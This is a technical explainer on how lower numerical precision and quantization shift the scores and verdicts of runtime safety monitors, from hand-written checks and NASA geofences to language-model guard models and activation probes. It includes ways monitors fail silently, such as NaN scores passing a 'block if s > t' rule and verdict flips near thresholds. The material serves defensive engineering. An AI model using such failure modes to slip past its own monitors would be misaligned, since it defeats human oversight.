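# How numerical precision and quantization change the behaviour of runtime safety monitors

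## What is a runtime safety monitor, and what does lower precision do to its numbers?

A runtime safety monitor is a check that runs alongside a working system, computes a number from the system's inputs or outputs, and intervenes when that number crosses a limit. It may raise an alarm, block an output, or hand control to a person or a simpler backup controller. Engineers fit monitors to drones, cars, surgical robots and large language models (the systems behind chatbots).

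A monitor has three parts: a score s(x) for each input x, a threshold t, and an action that follows when the score reaches the threshold. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, point out that most research on monitors for neural networks concerns the score and far less concerns the threshold, although a monitor with an excellent score and a badly placed threshold still leaves the system unsafe. Placing the threshold is a compromise between safety and availability. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, judge a monitor by the safety it adds, the hazard it leaves and the availability it takes away. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) notes that a monitor that raises a warning on every input makes the system safe but nearly useless.

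So someone has to tune t, usually by running the monitor on test inputs and looking at the scores. But the test run and the deployed monitor often use different arithmetic. A team may tune a classifier in 32-bit numbers on a server and then ship it in 8-bit integers on a phone, or run the same model on a different chip. Either change shifts the scores slightly without changing t.

Monitors of five kinds face this problem:

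- A hand-written check compares a measured quantity, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle, with a limit that an engineer chose.
- A safety classifier is a model that has learned from examples to label inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. If it screens the prompts and responses of a language model, its usual name is a guard model.
- A refusal is a language model's own declining of a harmful request. It has no explicit threshold, but the model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) by comparing scores, and a refusal begins when the opening of a refusal outscores the opening of an answer.
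- An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its output.
- A network with a proof is a neural network for which someone has shown mathematically that the output stays within stated bounds for a stated set of inputs.

A hand-written check performs only a few operations between the measurement and the verdict, so an engineer can follow the rounding on paper, while a learned monitor may perform billions of operations.

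### Floating point: spacing, range and order

Computers store most real numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Each number has a sign, significant bits and an exponent. The number of significant bits determines how closely the format can space values of similar size, and the number of exponent bits determines the range of values it can represent.

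| Format | Exponent bits | Significant bits | Spacing just above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 24 | 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 5 | 11 | 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 8 | 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

The counts of significant bits include an implicit leading 1 that the formats don't store. The spacing between representable numbers doubles at each power of two, so it is narrow near zero and wide for large values.

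A number that falls between two representable values is rounded to the nearer one. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which fp32 stores with an error of about 0.00000004, while fp16 and bf16 both round it to exactly 1. The relative error of a single rounding is at most about 0.4% in bf16 and 0.05% in fp16, a factor of eight that comes from fp16's three extra fraction bits. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) found about the same factor in two 8-billion-parameter language models. When only the number of inputs processed together changed, their activations moved 7.8 and 7.7 times as far in bf16 as in fp16.

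The bf16 format has a wider range than fp16 but coarser spacing between values. In fp16, a result above 65,504 overflows to infinity, and further arithmetic on infinities can produce NaN ("not a number"). When Khatri ran Google's Gemma-3-4B in fp16, every activation recorded from the middle of the network onward was NaN, and so was every output score. An ordered comparison with NaN is always false. If s were NaN on every input, a monitor written as "alarm if s > t" would never raise an alarm, and one written as "allow if s < t" would block everything.

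Rounding also makes the result of addition depend on the order, whereas in exact arithmetic (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Yuan and colleagues take a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1.0. If a and b are added first, their sum is 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. The nearest bf16 values are 1 and 1.0078, and 1.0043 is just past their midpoint, so it rounds up to 1.0078. If b and c are added first, 1.0027 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which also rounds down to 1. A monitor that alarms above 1.0 would fire in the first order but not the second. In fp32 the two orders give the same result for these numbers, but not for all numbers.

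Numerical analysts have known for decades that the order of a floating-point sum can change its result. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) describes summation algorithms that return identical bits in any order but require extra arithmetic. Ordinary neural-network software seldom uses them. It splits long sums among parallel units, and the split can change with the chip or with the number of other inputs in the batch.

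### A threshold of 0.995 in bf16

The spacing between representable numbers causes the most trouble when a threshold is close to 1, as when designers want an alarm only if the classifier is nearly certain. Suppose a monitor working in bf16 should fire when the probability of harm is at least 0.995. Between 0.5 and 1, bf16 numbers are 1/256 apart, and the two nearest to 0.995 are 254/256 = 0.9922 and 255/256 = 0.9961. The threshold rounds to 0.9961, and so does every score between about 0.9941 and 0.9980.

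| True score | Correct verdict | Score in bf16 | Rule "at least t" | Rule "greater than t" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9945 | no alarm | 0.9961 | alarm (wrong) | no alarm |
| 0.9975 | alarm | 0.9961 | alarm | no alarm (wrong) |

Neither rule is safe, because the two scores round to the same number and no comparison can separate them. Keeping only the threshold in fp32 does not solve the problem, because the score of 0.9945 still rounds to 0.9961, which exceeds 0.995 and would raise a false alarm under both rules.

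A better repair is to compare logits instead of probabilities. Most classifiers first compute a logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and convert it to a probability only at the end. A probability of 0.995 corresponds to a logit of ln(199), or about 5.29. In bf16, logits between 4 and 8 are spaced 1/32 apart, while probabilities just below 1 are spaced 1/256, or about 0.0039, apart. But near 0.995, a small change in the logit is multiplied by only p(1 − p) = 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.005, when converted to a change in probability. One logit step therefore changes the probability by about 0.00016, which makes the comparison about 25 times finer.

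Comparing logits gives the right verdict for both scores. The threshold rounds to 5.28125, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9949. The score of 0.9945 has a logit of 5.197, which rounds to 5.1875, below the threshold. The score of 0.9975 has a logit of 5.989, which rounds to 6.0, above it. The comparison must use the logit the classifier originally computed, because converting a rounded probability back into a logit does not recover the lost precision. Another option is for the classifier to compute the probability that an input is harmless, directly rather than by subtracting from 1. The threshold then becomes 0.005, where bf16 numbers are only 1/32,768 apart.

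### Integer quantization

Quantization stores a network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in fewer bits, and sometimes its activations too. The usual targets are 8-bit or 4-bit integers. *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) calls 4 bits the most widely adopted setting for deploying language models. The standard formula is

q = round(x / step) + zero point

after which the software limits q to the integers that fit, from 0 to 255 for 8 bits. To use the value, it reverses the map and computes step × (q − zero point). The zero point is the integer that represents 0. It has to represent 0 exactly, as *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) explains, because networks routinely pad their inputs with zeros and would otherwise pick up an error at every padded position.

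For example, 8 bits can divide the range from −1 to 1.55 into 255 steps of 0.01, with a zero point of 100. The number 0.374 is then stored as 37 + 100 = 137 and converts back to 0.37, an error of 0.004. The error for any value inside the range is at most half a step, here 0.005. With 4 bits there are only 15 steps of 0.17, so the same number converts back to 0.34 and the maximum error grows to 0.085. Values outside the range are clipped to its nearest end, so their error has no such limit. In 8 bits, 2.0 would need the integer 300, but it is stored as 255 and converts back to 1.55. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) describes the trade-off: a wider range clips fewer values but makes every step larger.

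If rounding errors are spread evenly within a step, as is usually assumed, their variance is one-twelfth of the square of the step size. Each extra bit halves the step and so cuts the variance about fourfold (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). Smaller groups also reduce the error. If each block of 32 weights has its own step, an unusually large weight makes rounding coarser only for the 31 others in its block, not for the rest of the layer.

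The half-step bound applies to each stored number, but a monitor's score combines many of them. Suppose a score adds up 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of size 1, with a step of 0.01. If every error were half a step and had the same sign, the score would be off by about 20. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is about 0.18. Because these figures are so far apart, worst-case bounds are not very informative about large networks, and most of the evidence on converted monitors comes from measurement.

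Weight-only quantization schemes store the weights in few bits and keep the activations in 16-bit floating point. Weight-plus-activation schemes convert both, which saves more computation but, according to *SliderQuant* (2026), makes the model more sensitive to quantization error. Outliers cause much of this sensitivity. *CodeGEMM* (2025) reports that a few activations in language models exceed typical values by more than 2,000 times. If one 8-bit scale has to cover that range in both directions, its step is about 16 times a typical activation, and the typical activations all round to zero. LLM.int8(), an early weight-plus-activation scheme, therefore keeps the outliers in 16-bit floating point. ONNX Runtime's *Quantize ONNX Models*, the guide to a common program for running trained networks, distinguishes static quantization, which fixes the activation scale in advance from sample data,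 from dynamic quantization, which recomputes it for each input and is slower.

They also differ in when the conversion happens. Post-training quantization converts a finished model with little or no further data. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the model adapts to it, which takes more work and usually gives better results at low bit widths. Language models are expensive to retrain, so post-training methods dominate there, and three names recur:

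- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, rounds the weights of a layer column by column and adjusts the columns still to come so that they compensate for the error so far. It converted a model with 175 billion parameters to 3 or 4 bits in about four GPU hours.
- AWQ, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, protects the roughly 1% of weight channels that handle the largest activations. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, which shrinks their share of the error.
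- GGUF is a file format for quantized weights. The program llama.cpp uses it to run models on ordinary computers.

In one AWQ experiment, Lin and colleagues rounded OPT-6.7B, an older open language model, to 3 bits, and its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the channels in fp16 lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels by activation size, but only to 22.37 when they chose them by weight size. Which weights matter therefore depends on the data that flows through them. GPTQ and AWQ both use a small calibration sample to represent that data, and Lin and colleagues warn that GPTQ can overfit to it. A sample of general text may contain very little of the rare, harmful material that a monitor has to detect.

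### The margin rule

The margin of an input x is |s(x) − t|, the distance between its score and the threshold. If numerical error changes the score by at most e and the margin is greater than e, the verdict cannot change, because the error is too small to move the score across the threshold.

The rule is easy to misapply because the error e has to cover movement in both the score and the threshold. In the bf16 example, the score of 0.9975 had a margin of 0.0025, and rounding moves a score in that range by at most 0.00195. The verdict still flipped because rounding also moved the threshold, from 0.995 to 0.9961. Similarly, when a classifier picks the larger of two logits, each logit can move by e in opposite directions, so the gap between them has to exceed 2e to guarantee the same choice.

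Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *When Bits Break Recourse*, prove this version of the rule and apply it to models used for credit and similar decisions. They studied recourse, the smallest change to a person's data that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. The resulting points lie just across the decision boundary, so their margins are small. On a census dataset, 4-bit quantization-aware training lowered accuracy only from 85.8% to 85.6%, but 16.3% of the recommended changes no longer worked on the quantized model. None of the points whose margin satisfied the rule failed, which was nearly certain in advance because the team had estimated the numerical error at the same points. The more informative result is that their own training method, which rewards the model for keeping these decisions, raised the share of points with a safe margin from 71% to 86%.

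The rule gives only a sufficient condition for the decision to stay the same. Inside the margin, the decision may or may not flip, depending on the direction of the error. Nobody knows e exactly for a large network, so people estimate it by running the same inputs through both versions of the monitor. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that those inputs resemble future ones.

### Counting the verdicts that changed

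Accuracy, the share of inputs that get the right verdict, is a poor measure for this purpose, although it is the most familiar one for classifiers. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that trigger the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that do. A verdict flip occurs when the same input gets different verdicts under two numerical configurations. Flips can be counted by running both versions of the monitor on the same set of inputs, which don't need labels.

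The following invented figures show a monitor on 100 harmful and 900 harmless inputs, before and after two different conversions.

| | Original | Conversion A | Conversion B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs caught | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Recall | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 2.0% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Verdict flips | – | 20 | 20 |

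Both conversions leave accuracy unchanged. Under conversion A, all 20 flips go from alarm to silence. The monitor misses ten harmful inputs it used to catch, but it also stops raising ten false alarms, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. Conversion B removes four correct alarms and six false ones, and adds four new correct alarms and six new false ones. Recall and the false-positive rate therefore stay the same too, and only an input-by-input comparison shows that the monitor's decisions changed.

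These figures all depend on t, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. If every score falls by the same amount and t stays fixed, AUROC doesn't change, but the monitor can lose much of its recall.

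### Jitter, shift and loss of ranking

Lower precision can change a monitor's scores in three ways, each needing a different remedy. The scores can jitter, each moving a little in its own direction. They can shift together. Or their order can change so much that the monitor no longer ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones.

Real conversions mix shift, jitter and changes in ranking, and a simple linear score shows where each comes from. Quantization replaces the weights w with w + d, where d is the same for every input, so the score w·x changes by d·x. The part of this change that comes from the average input is the same for every score, so it shifts them all equally. The part that comes from x's deviation from that average varies between inputs. It looks like jitter while it is small and disturbs the ranking once it grows to the size of the gap between harmful and harmless scores.

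Khatri found nearly pure jitter in activation probes under changes of floating-point format and batch size. When the probes read the twentieth token that a model had generated, 2.76% of verdicts flipped between runs, partly because some runs had by then produced different text. Accuracy on the same inputs moved by only 0.31 percentage points. The flips were almost symmetric, with 6,671 in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points. A new threshold does not undo jitter, because inputs near the boundary have moved in both directions. But if e bounds the error, lowering the threshold from t to t − e guarantees that the monitor still catches everything it caught before. This adds false alarms, which can come only from inputs whose original scores lay between t − 2e and t. More precise arithmetic removes the cause of the jitter.

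If conversion shifts every score by the same amount, a new threshold can correct the error. Suppose two harmful inputs score 0.62 and 0.71, two harmless ones score 0.40 and 0.55, and the threshold t is 0.6. If conversion lowers every score by 0.1, the monitor misses one of the harmful inputs, and a threshold of 0.5 restores all four verdicts. Choosing the right threshold still takes care. Dang and colleagues tuned thresholds for 24 image-classification monitors in 864 experiments, using a common criterion that balances missed errors against false alarms. In 116 of those experiments, the procedure set the threshold so low that the monitor rejected every input in the evaluation set.

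Now suppose conversion leaves the harmful inputs at 0.52 and 0.61 and the harmless ones at 0.30 and 0.57. Any threshold that catches both harmful inputs also flags the harmless input at 0.57. AUROC has fallen from 1 to 0.75, and moving t can only trade that false alarm for a missed harmful input. Ties cause a similar problem because no threshold can separate inputs with the same score. In the bf16 example, a range of scores all rounded to 0.9961. Integer hardware can also create ties through saturation, when it clips results that are too large to store to the largest value that fits. Fixing these problems requires changing the scores themselves, through more bits, a different quantization method or quantization-aware training.

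The risk that a monitor will no longer rank its inputs correctly grows as the model is stored in fewer bits. *D²Quant* (2026) reports that weight-only methods often deteriorate sharply below 4 bits. The damage also varies by task. When Kurt converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to the smallest 3-bit GGUF format in the comparison, its score fell from 77.6 to 68.3 on school mathematics but only from 72.5 to 71.9 on a test of common sense. A good result on one general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a monitor built on the same model still ranks its inputs correctly.

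## Can a simple threshold check give the wrong answer because of rounding?

Yes, but a hand-written check usually has far more precision than it needs, so rounding matters only very close to the limit. These checks include range limits on a temperature or pressure, geofences (virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross), separation checks between aircraft, and tests of whether a machine still behaves as its designers' model predicts. They all end in a comparison that the designers worked out with exact real numbers but the computer evaluates in floating point.

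Titolo, Moscato and Muñoz (2020), in *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code*, call a comparison an unstable test if its computed result differs from the exact one for some input. Suppose an alarm should fire when two leak rates add up to more than 0.3. For rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the exact sum is 0.3, so the alarm should stay silent. But a monitor working in double precision (64-bit floating point) computes the sum as 0.30000000000000004, so the alarm fires.

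That mistake causes one false alarm, but taking a wrong branch can do more damage than the size of the rounding error suggests. *Automatic Generation of Guard-Stable Floating-Point Code* (Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from software that resolves conflicts between aircraft. A function returns 1 if a computed quantity is at least 0 and −1 otherwise, and the result helps decide which way an aircraft turns. The two aircraft coordinate only by following the same rule. When the quantity is near zero, a tiny error can turn 1 into −1, and an aircraft may then turn the wrong way.

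### The Patriot failure of 1991

Rounding errors can also build up until they exceed a margin that seemed large enough. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), traced the failure to how the system's computer converted time.

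After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only radar returns from the range gate, a window around the predicted position. This was in effect a threshold check on the distance between the predicted and observed positions.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, which the software multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. In Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value works out as 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which loses about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. A hundred hours contain 3.6 million ticks, so the loss grew to about 0.34 seconds. GAO lists the effect on the range gate:

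| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Israeli data had shown a 20% shift after eight hours, and Patriot officials said the system would lose a Scud at a 50% shift, which would occur after about 20 hours. Combined with the distances in the table, these percentages imply a gate about 275 metres wide, with a margin of about 137 metres on each side. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so at either speed the shift would have put the target far outside the gate.

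Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, almost all of the error cancels when the computer subtracts them. Skeel attributed the dangerous error to a partial upgrade. When programmers adapted the system to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate conversion routine but called it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The program therefore subtracted a truncated time from an accurate one, and the full 0.34-second error remained.

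The designers had expected a Patriot to run for only a few hours at one site. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset its clock to zero. Four days before the attack, the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

A floating-point clock can drift much further. In *Drift of a clock using floating-point numbers*, Marché and Ayad analysed a program that adds 0.1 to an fp32 number at every tick. The stored value of 0.1 is too large by 0.0000000015, which alone would add 0.0015 seconds over a million ticks, or about 28 hours. But every addition also rounds its result, and the spacing between fp32 numbers widens as the time grows. Near the end of the run, a single addition can be off by 1/256 of a second. Marché and Ayad used automatic provers to show that the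 total drift is at most about 4,000 seconds.

They point out that the real error is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel, but the cancellation is only partial. Once the clock passes 32,768 seconds, each tick advances it by 0.1015625 instead of 0.1. After a million ticks it reads about 100,958 seconds instead of 100,000, a drift of 16 minutes, which is about a quarter of the proved bound. The Patriot's drift was far smaller because its software kept a whole-number count of ticks and converted it to seconds with one multiplication.

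Marché and Ayad recommend a tick that the computer can store exactly, such as 1/8 of a second. An fp32 clock with that tick makes no error for 24 days, then stops advancing. At 2,097,152 seconds, the next fp32 number is a quarter of a second away, so adding an eighth rounds back to the same value. Counting ticks in a sufficiently wide integer avoids this problem.

### Bounding the error before the program runs

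For the clock, Marché and Ayad had to write down by hand how the error grows from one tick to the next. PRECiSA, a tool from NASA and the National Institute of Aerospace, derives such bounds automatically by static analysis, which means that it examines a program without running it. It works in four steps:

1. It gives every input an initial rounding error of at most half the local spacing.
2. It carries the errors through each operation. If two numbers have errors of at most e₁ and e₂, their sum has an error of at most e₁ + e₂ plus half the spacing at the largest value the sum could take.
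3. At each "if", it follows every combination of exact and computed branches, including those in which the two disagree. For a disagreement, it adds the difference between the two branches' results to the error.
4. Given ranges for the inputs, it searches for the largest value that the resulting error formula can reach.

Suppose a program adds 1000.1 and 24.3 in fp32. Storing the inputs introduces rounding errors of at most 0.0000305 and 0.00000095, respectively. The sum lies just above 1,024, where rounding adds an error of at most 0.000061, half the spacing between neighbouring fp32 values. The total error is at most about 0.000093. PRECiSA, described in *Automatic Estimation of Verified Floating-Point Round-Off Errors via Static Analysis* by Moscato, Titolo and colleagues, computes such bounds and produces a proof certificate for each one. A separate proof assistant, PVS, can check the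 certificate, so users don't have to trust PRECiSA's own calculation.

The tool then uses the bound e to rewrite the comparison. Take a test that answers yes if x × y is at least z and no otherwise. PRECiSA moves everything to one side and splits the test in three:

| Computed value of x × y − z | Answer |
|---|---|
| at least e | yes |
| less than −e | no |
| anything else | warning: too close to call |

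This builds the margin rule into the program. For a condition of the form "A and B", the rewritten test returns true only if both parts are certainly true, and false if either part is certainly false. Titolo and colleagues proved in PVS that whenever the new program returns anything other than a warning, it follows the same path as the exact calculation. The guarantee holds only if the inputs stay within the ranges for which PRECiSA computed e.

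It usually makes sense for a safety monitor to treat a warning as an alarm. The monitor then catches everything the exact check would have caught, but it also raises some false alarms near the limit.

### A geofence that can answer "too close to call"

*Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (Moscato, Titolo and colleagues) applies the method to a geofence check from PolyCARP, a NASA software library. The check decides whether a drone is inside a polygon by counting how many times the polygon's boundary winds around the drone.

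The algorithm treats the drone's position as the origin and goes around the polygon edge by edge, finding which of the four quadrants each end lies in. An edge that begins and ends in the same quadrant contributes 0. An edge into a neighbouring quadrant contributes 1 if it runs counterclockwise and −1 if clockwise. An edge into the opposite quadrant contributes 2 or −2, depending on the sign of a determinant (a difference of two products). If the contributions add up to 0, the drone is outside the polygon. They add up to 4 if the boundary winds around the drone once counterclockwise.

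Each of these decisions depends on the sign of a computed difference. Moscato and colleagues describe a polygon with an edge from (1, 1) to (3, 2). For a point at about (2.0000000000000002, 1.5), just beside the edge's midpoint, the exact algorithm returns 0 (outside), but the double-precision version returns 4 (inside).

PolyCARP already has a buffer around the boundary, meant to contain all the doubtful positions. However, an edge's contribution can also be wrong away from that edge. At x = 4 and y ≈ 1.0000000000000001, more than one unit from the same edge, the exact contribution is −1 and the computed one is 0. Moscato and colleagues mention a conjecture that an error in another edge's contribution always cancels such a mistake when the drone is far from the boundary, but they know of no proof.

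Their rewritten version doesn't need the conjecture. If a vertex is so nearly aligned with the drone, horizontally or vertically, that its quadrant is uncertain, the function returns a warning, which becomes the result of the whole check. PRECiSA generates the C code, Frama-C generates the conditions that the code must meet to be correct, and the team proved those conditions in PVS. So whenever the check answers inside or outside, the exact algorithm would give the same answer. The proof assumes that the exact winding rule is correct, based on an earlier proof that it agrees with another point-in-polygon algorithm.

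### What the extra warnings cost

None of the PRECiSA papers reports how often its rewritten checks raise false warnings in flight, but a rough estimate is possible for the geofence. For coordinates between −1,000 and 1,000, PRECiSA bounds the error in the difference between two x-coordinates at 3.64 × 10⁻¹² in double precision. If the coordinates are in metres, that is far less than the width of an atom.

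Suppose the polygon has ten vertices and the drone is equally likely to be anywhere in that square. The quadrant tests give a warning if the drone is within e of a horizontal or vertical line through a vertex. There are at most 20 such lines, and each has a warning strip 2e wide in a square 2,000 metres across. The following table uses PRECiSA's bound for double precision and the addition rule for the two shorter formats. It leaves out warnings from the determinant.

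| Format | Error bound e (metres) | Largest share of positions with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Double precision | 0.00000000000364 | less than 1 in 10 trillion |
| fp32 | 0.00012 | about 2 in a million |
| fp16 | 1 | 2% |

So the warnings cost almost nothing in double precision and become a real nuisance in 16 bits.

But real positions are not spread so evenly. If the navigation system reports positions to the nearest centimetre and the vertices lie on the same grid, the drone will sometimes be exactly level with a vertex. The computed difference is then 0, which is smaller than e, so the check gives a warning even in double precision. This happens for up to 1 position in 10,000, and a drone hovering level with a vertex would get a warning at every check. The program could resolve these cases by repeating the comparison in exact fractions, which is slower but rarely necessary.

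The method also takes engineering time. In *A provably correct floating-point implementation of Well Clear Avionics Concepts*, Ferreira, Moscato and colleagues applied it to a check of whether two aircraft are too close, or soon will be, from DAIDALUS, NASA's library for keeping drones away from other aircraft. They first ran PRECiSA on the full specification, but stopped it after three hours because it had produced nothing. They then split the specification into six cases according to the aircraft's relative motion and proved that together the cases matched the original. PRECiSA generated code for all six in under 15 minutes. The team wrote by hand the top-level function that chooses among the cases.

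### Deriving the check from a safety proof

A person chooses the condition that a geofence or separation check monitors, whereas *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the condition from a proof that a model of the whole system is safe. Its example is a water tank that has a capacity of m litres, currently holds x litres, and must never overflow. The controller runs at least once every T seconds and may choose any flow f between −1 and (m − x)/T litres per second. Even at the maximum flow, no more than m − x litres enter before the controller runs again, so the tank cannot overflow. A theorem prover confirms this for any number of cycles.

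The proof covers the model, but the real tank runs on unverified controller code. ModelPlex therefore checks in each cycle whether the verified model could have gone from the last measured state to the current one. A theorem prover uses logical rules to reduce this check to arithmetic on the measured values. For the controller's choice, the check is essentially −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T. A similar condition tests whether the water level has changed as the model predicts. If either condition fails, a fallback action covered by the proof takes over.

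All of this assumes exact real numbers, as do proofs about neural networks, but a real monitor rounds its numbers. Suppose the tank holds 1,000 litres, T is one second, and the monitor works in fp16. A content of 999.7 litres rounds to 999.5, because fp16 numbers of that size are half a litre apart. The monitor computes room for 0.5 litres when there is room for only 0.3. If the controller asks for 0.4 litres per second, the monitor approves it and the tank overflows by 0.1 litres.

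VeriPhy, a toolchain that Bohrer, Tan and colleagues presented in 2018, accounts for rounding with interval arithmetic. It represents each quantity by two machine integers, a lower and an upper bound on the exact value, and rounds outward after every operation so that the exact value stays between them. A comparison counts as true only if it holds for every value in the intervals. A verified compiler then turns the monitor into machine code. In the tank example, an interval would place the content between 999.5 and 1,000 litres and the free room between 0 and 0.5. A request for 0.4 litres might not fit, so the monitor would reject it. As with PRECiSA's warnings, the drawback is that the monitor also rejects some safe requests. PRECiSA computes its error bound before the program runs, for the worst case over a range of inputs, while VeriPhy computes its intervals from the current values as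 the program runs.

### Errors that arrive with the measurement

In a double-precision check, the sensor usually introduces much more error than the arithmetic. In *Robust Monitoring for Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Finkbeiner, Keller and colleagues study how sensor errors pass through monitors written in RTLola, a language for processing streams of measurements. They call a monitor ε-δ-robust if changing its inputs by at most ε never changes its outputs by more than δ.

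To find δ, they describe two copies of the monitor to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. The inputs of the two copies may differ by up to ε, and the solver looks for the largest difference between the outputs. For a robust monitor of an artificial pancreas, this took at most 40 seconds with one measure of the difference and at most 100 seconds with another. It took much longer for a monitor with no finite δ.

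A simplified version of the pancreas monitor shows where rounding could matter. It treats any blood glucose reading of 300 or more as a sensor fault and replaces it with the last accepted value. It raises an alarm if the cleaned value is above 120 or below 60. At the cutoff of 300, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the cleaned value, although Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the cleaning step as robust because a change in the input either passes through unchanged or has no effect. If the last accepted value was 110, a reading of 299 passes through and raises the alarm, while a reading of 300 is replaced with 110 and does not.

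They specifically say that a full analysis must include this comparison. By contrast, they regard the alarm's own limits as sensitive to small errors by design, because a limit of 60 is meant to separate 60 from everything below it. Their prototype therefore covers only numerical outputs, not the final yes-or-no verdict. To keep small errors from changing that verdict, a designer still needs a margin or a "too close to call" answer at the limit.

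### When the score is not a number

An error bound doesn't help if the score is NaN, because the comparison in "block if the score exceeds t" is then false and the input gets through. In Khatri's fp16 runs of Gemma-3-4B, NaN scores appeared in all three datasets and at every batch size. Other users attribute the fault to the way the model scales its inputs and to some unusually large weights, which together push activations out of fp16's range.

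Every output score was NaN, but the activations Khatri recorded after the third of the model's 34 blocks were still finite. The model's choice of each new token is then meaningless, yet the third block computes ordinary-looking numbers from the resulting text. A monitor that reads an early block could therefore report a normal score while the model has failed, so it should check the model's output scores as well as its own.

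The safe way to write the test is to make permission depend on a comparison that succeeds:

| Rule | Score is NaN | Score is −∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Block if s > t | allows | allows |
| Allow if s ≤ t, otherwise block | blocks | allows |
| Allow if s is finite and s ≤ t, otherwise block | blocks | blocks |

The three rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers. The last is the safest because an infinite score is also a sign that the calculation has overflowed.

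PRECiSA's three-way test also handles NaN correctly, because both comparisons fail and the program gives a warning. The original geofence code instead puts a vertex with NaN coordinates in the fourth quadrant, because it chooses that quadrant whenever the tests for the other three fail. The determinant could also easily become NaN in fp16. It subtracts one product from another, and each product can reach 4 million when coordinates go up to 1,000. If both overflow to infinity, the result is NaN, because infinity minus infinity is undefined. The original code would then count that edge as −2, while the rewritten code would give a warning.

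A correctly written check can still miss a NaN if earlier code replaces it with a number. In C, fmax returns 0 when given NaN and 0, so code that uses it to keep scores between 0 and 1 can turn a NaN into a score that looks harmless. Some compiler options for faster arithmetic let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, and it may then delete the check for finite values or turn the safe rule back into the unsafe one. In a running average, a single NaN makes every later average NaN until someone resets it. The check for finite values therefore belongs before any clipping or averaging. Developers can test the compiled monitor by giving it a NaN and confirming that it blocks.

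Developers can also prove that a small program cannot overflow. Earlier work with PRECiSA did not check for overflow, but Ferreira and colleagues used a model of floating point that includes NaN and infinity. Their proof certificates establish that, for given input ranges, every intermediate result stays within the format's range. If PVS cannot complete that proof automatically, the developer knows to look for a possible overflow.

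## Does a quantized safety classifier still catch what it caught before?

A safety classifier quantized to 8 bits still catches most of what it caught before, and one quantized to 4 bits often does too. However, Meta's widely used Llama Guard models catch slightly fewer harmful inputs after quantization, and the drop is far larger for some image classifiers. Unlike the geofence check, these networks are too large for useful error bounds, so the evidence comes from testing each classifier before and after quantization.

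### Flips cluster near the decision boundary

In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) measured which predictions flipped. One experiment used a small image classifier and 10,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Kiselev rounded the trained model's weights and left the activations in floating point. Each picture's margin was the gap between the original model's two highest logits, and the 20% of test pictures with the smallest margins formed a "boundary band".

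| Bits | Flips among all pictures | Flips within the boundary band | Share of all flips that lie in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | more than 99% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 67% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 41% |

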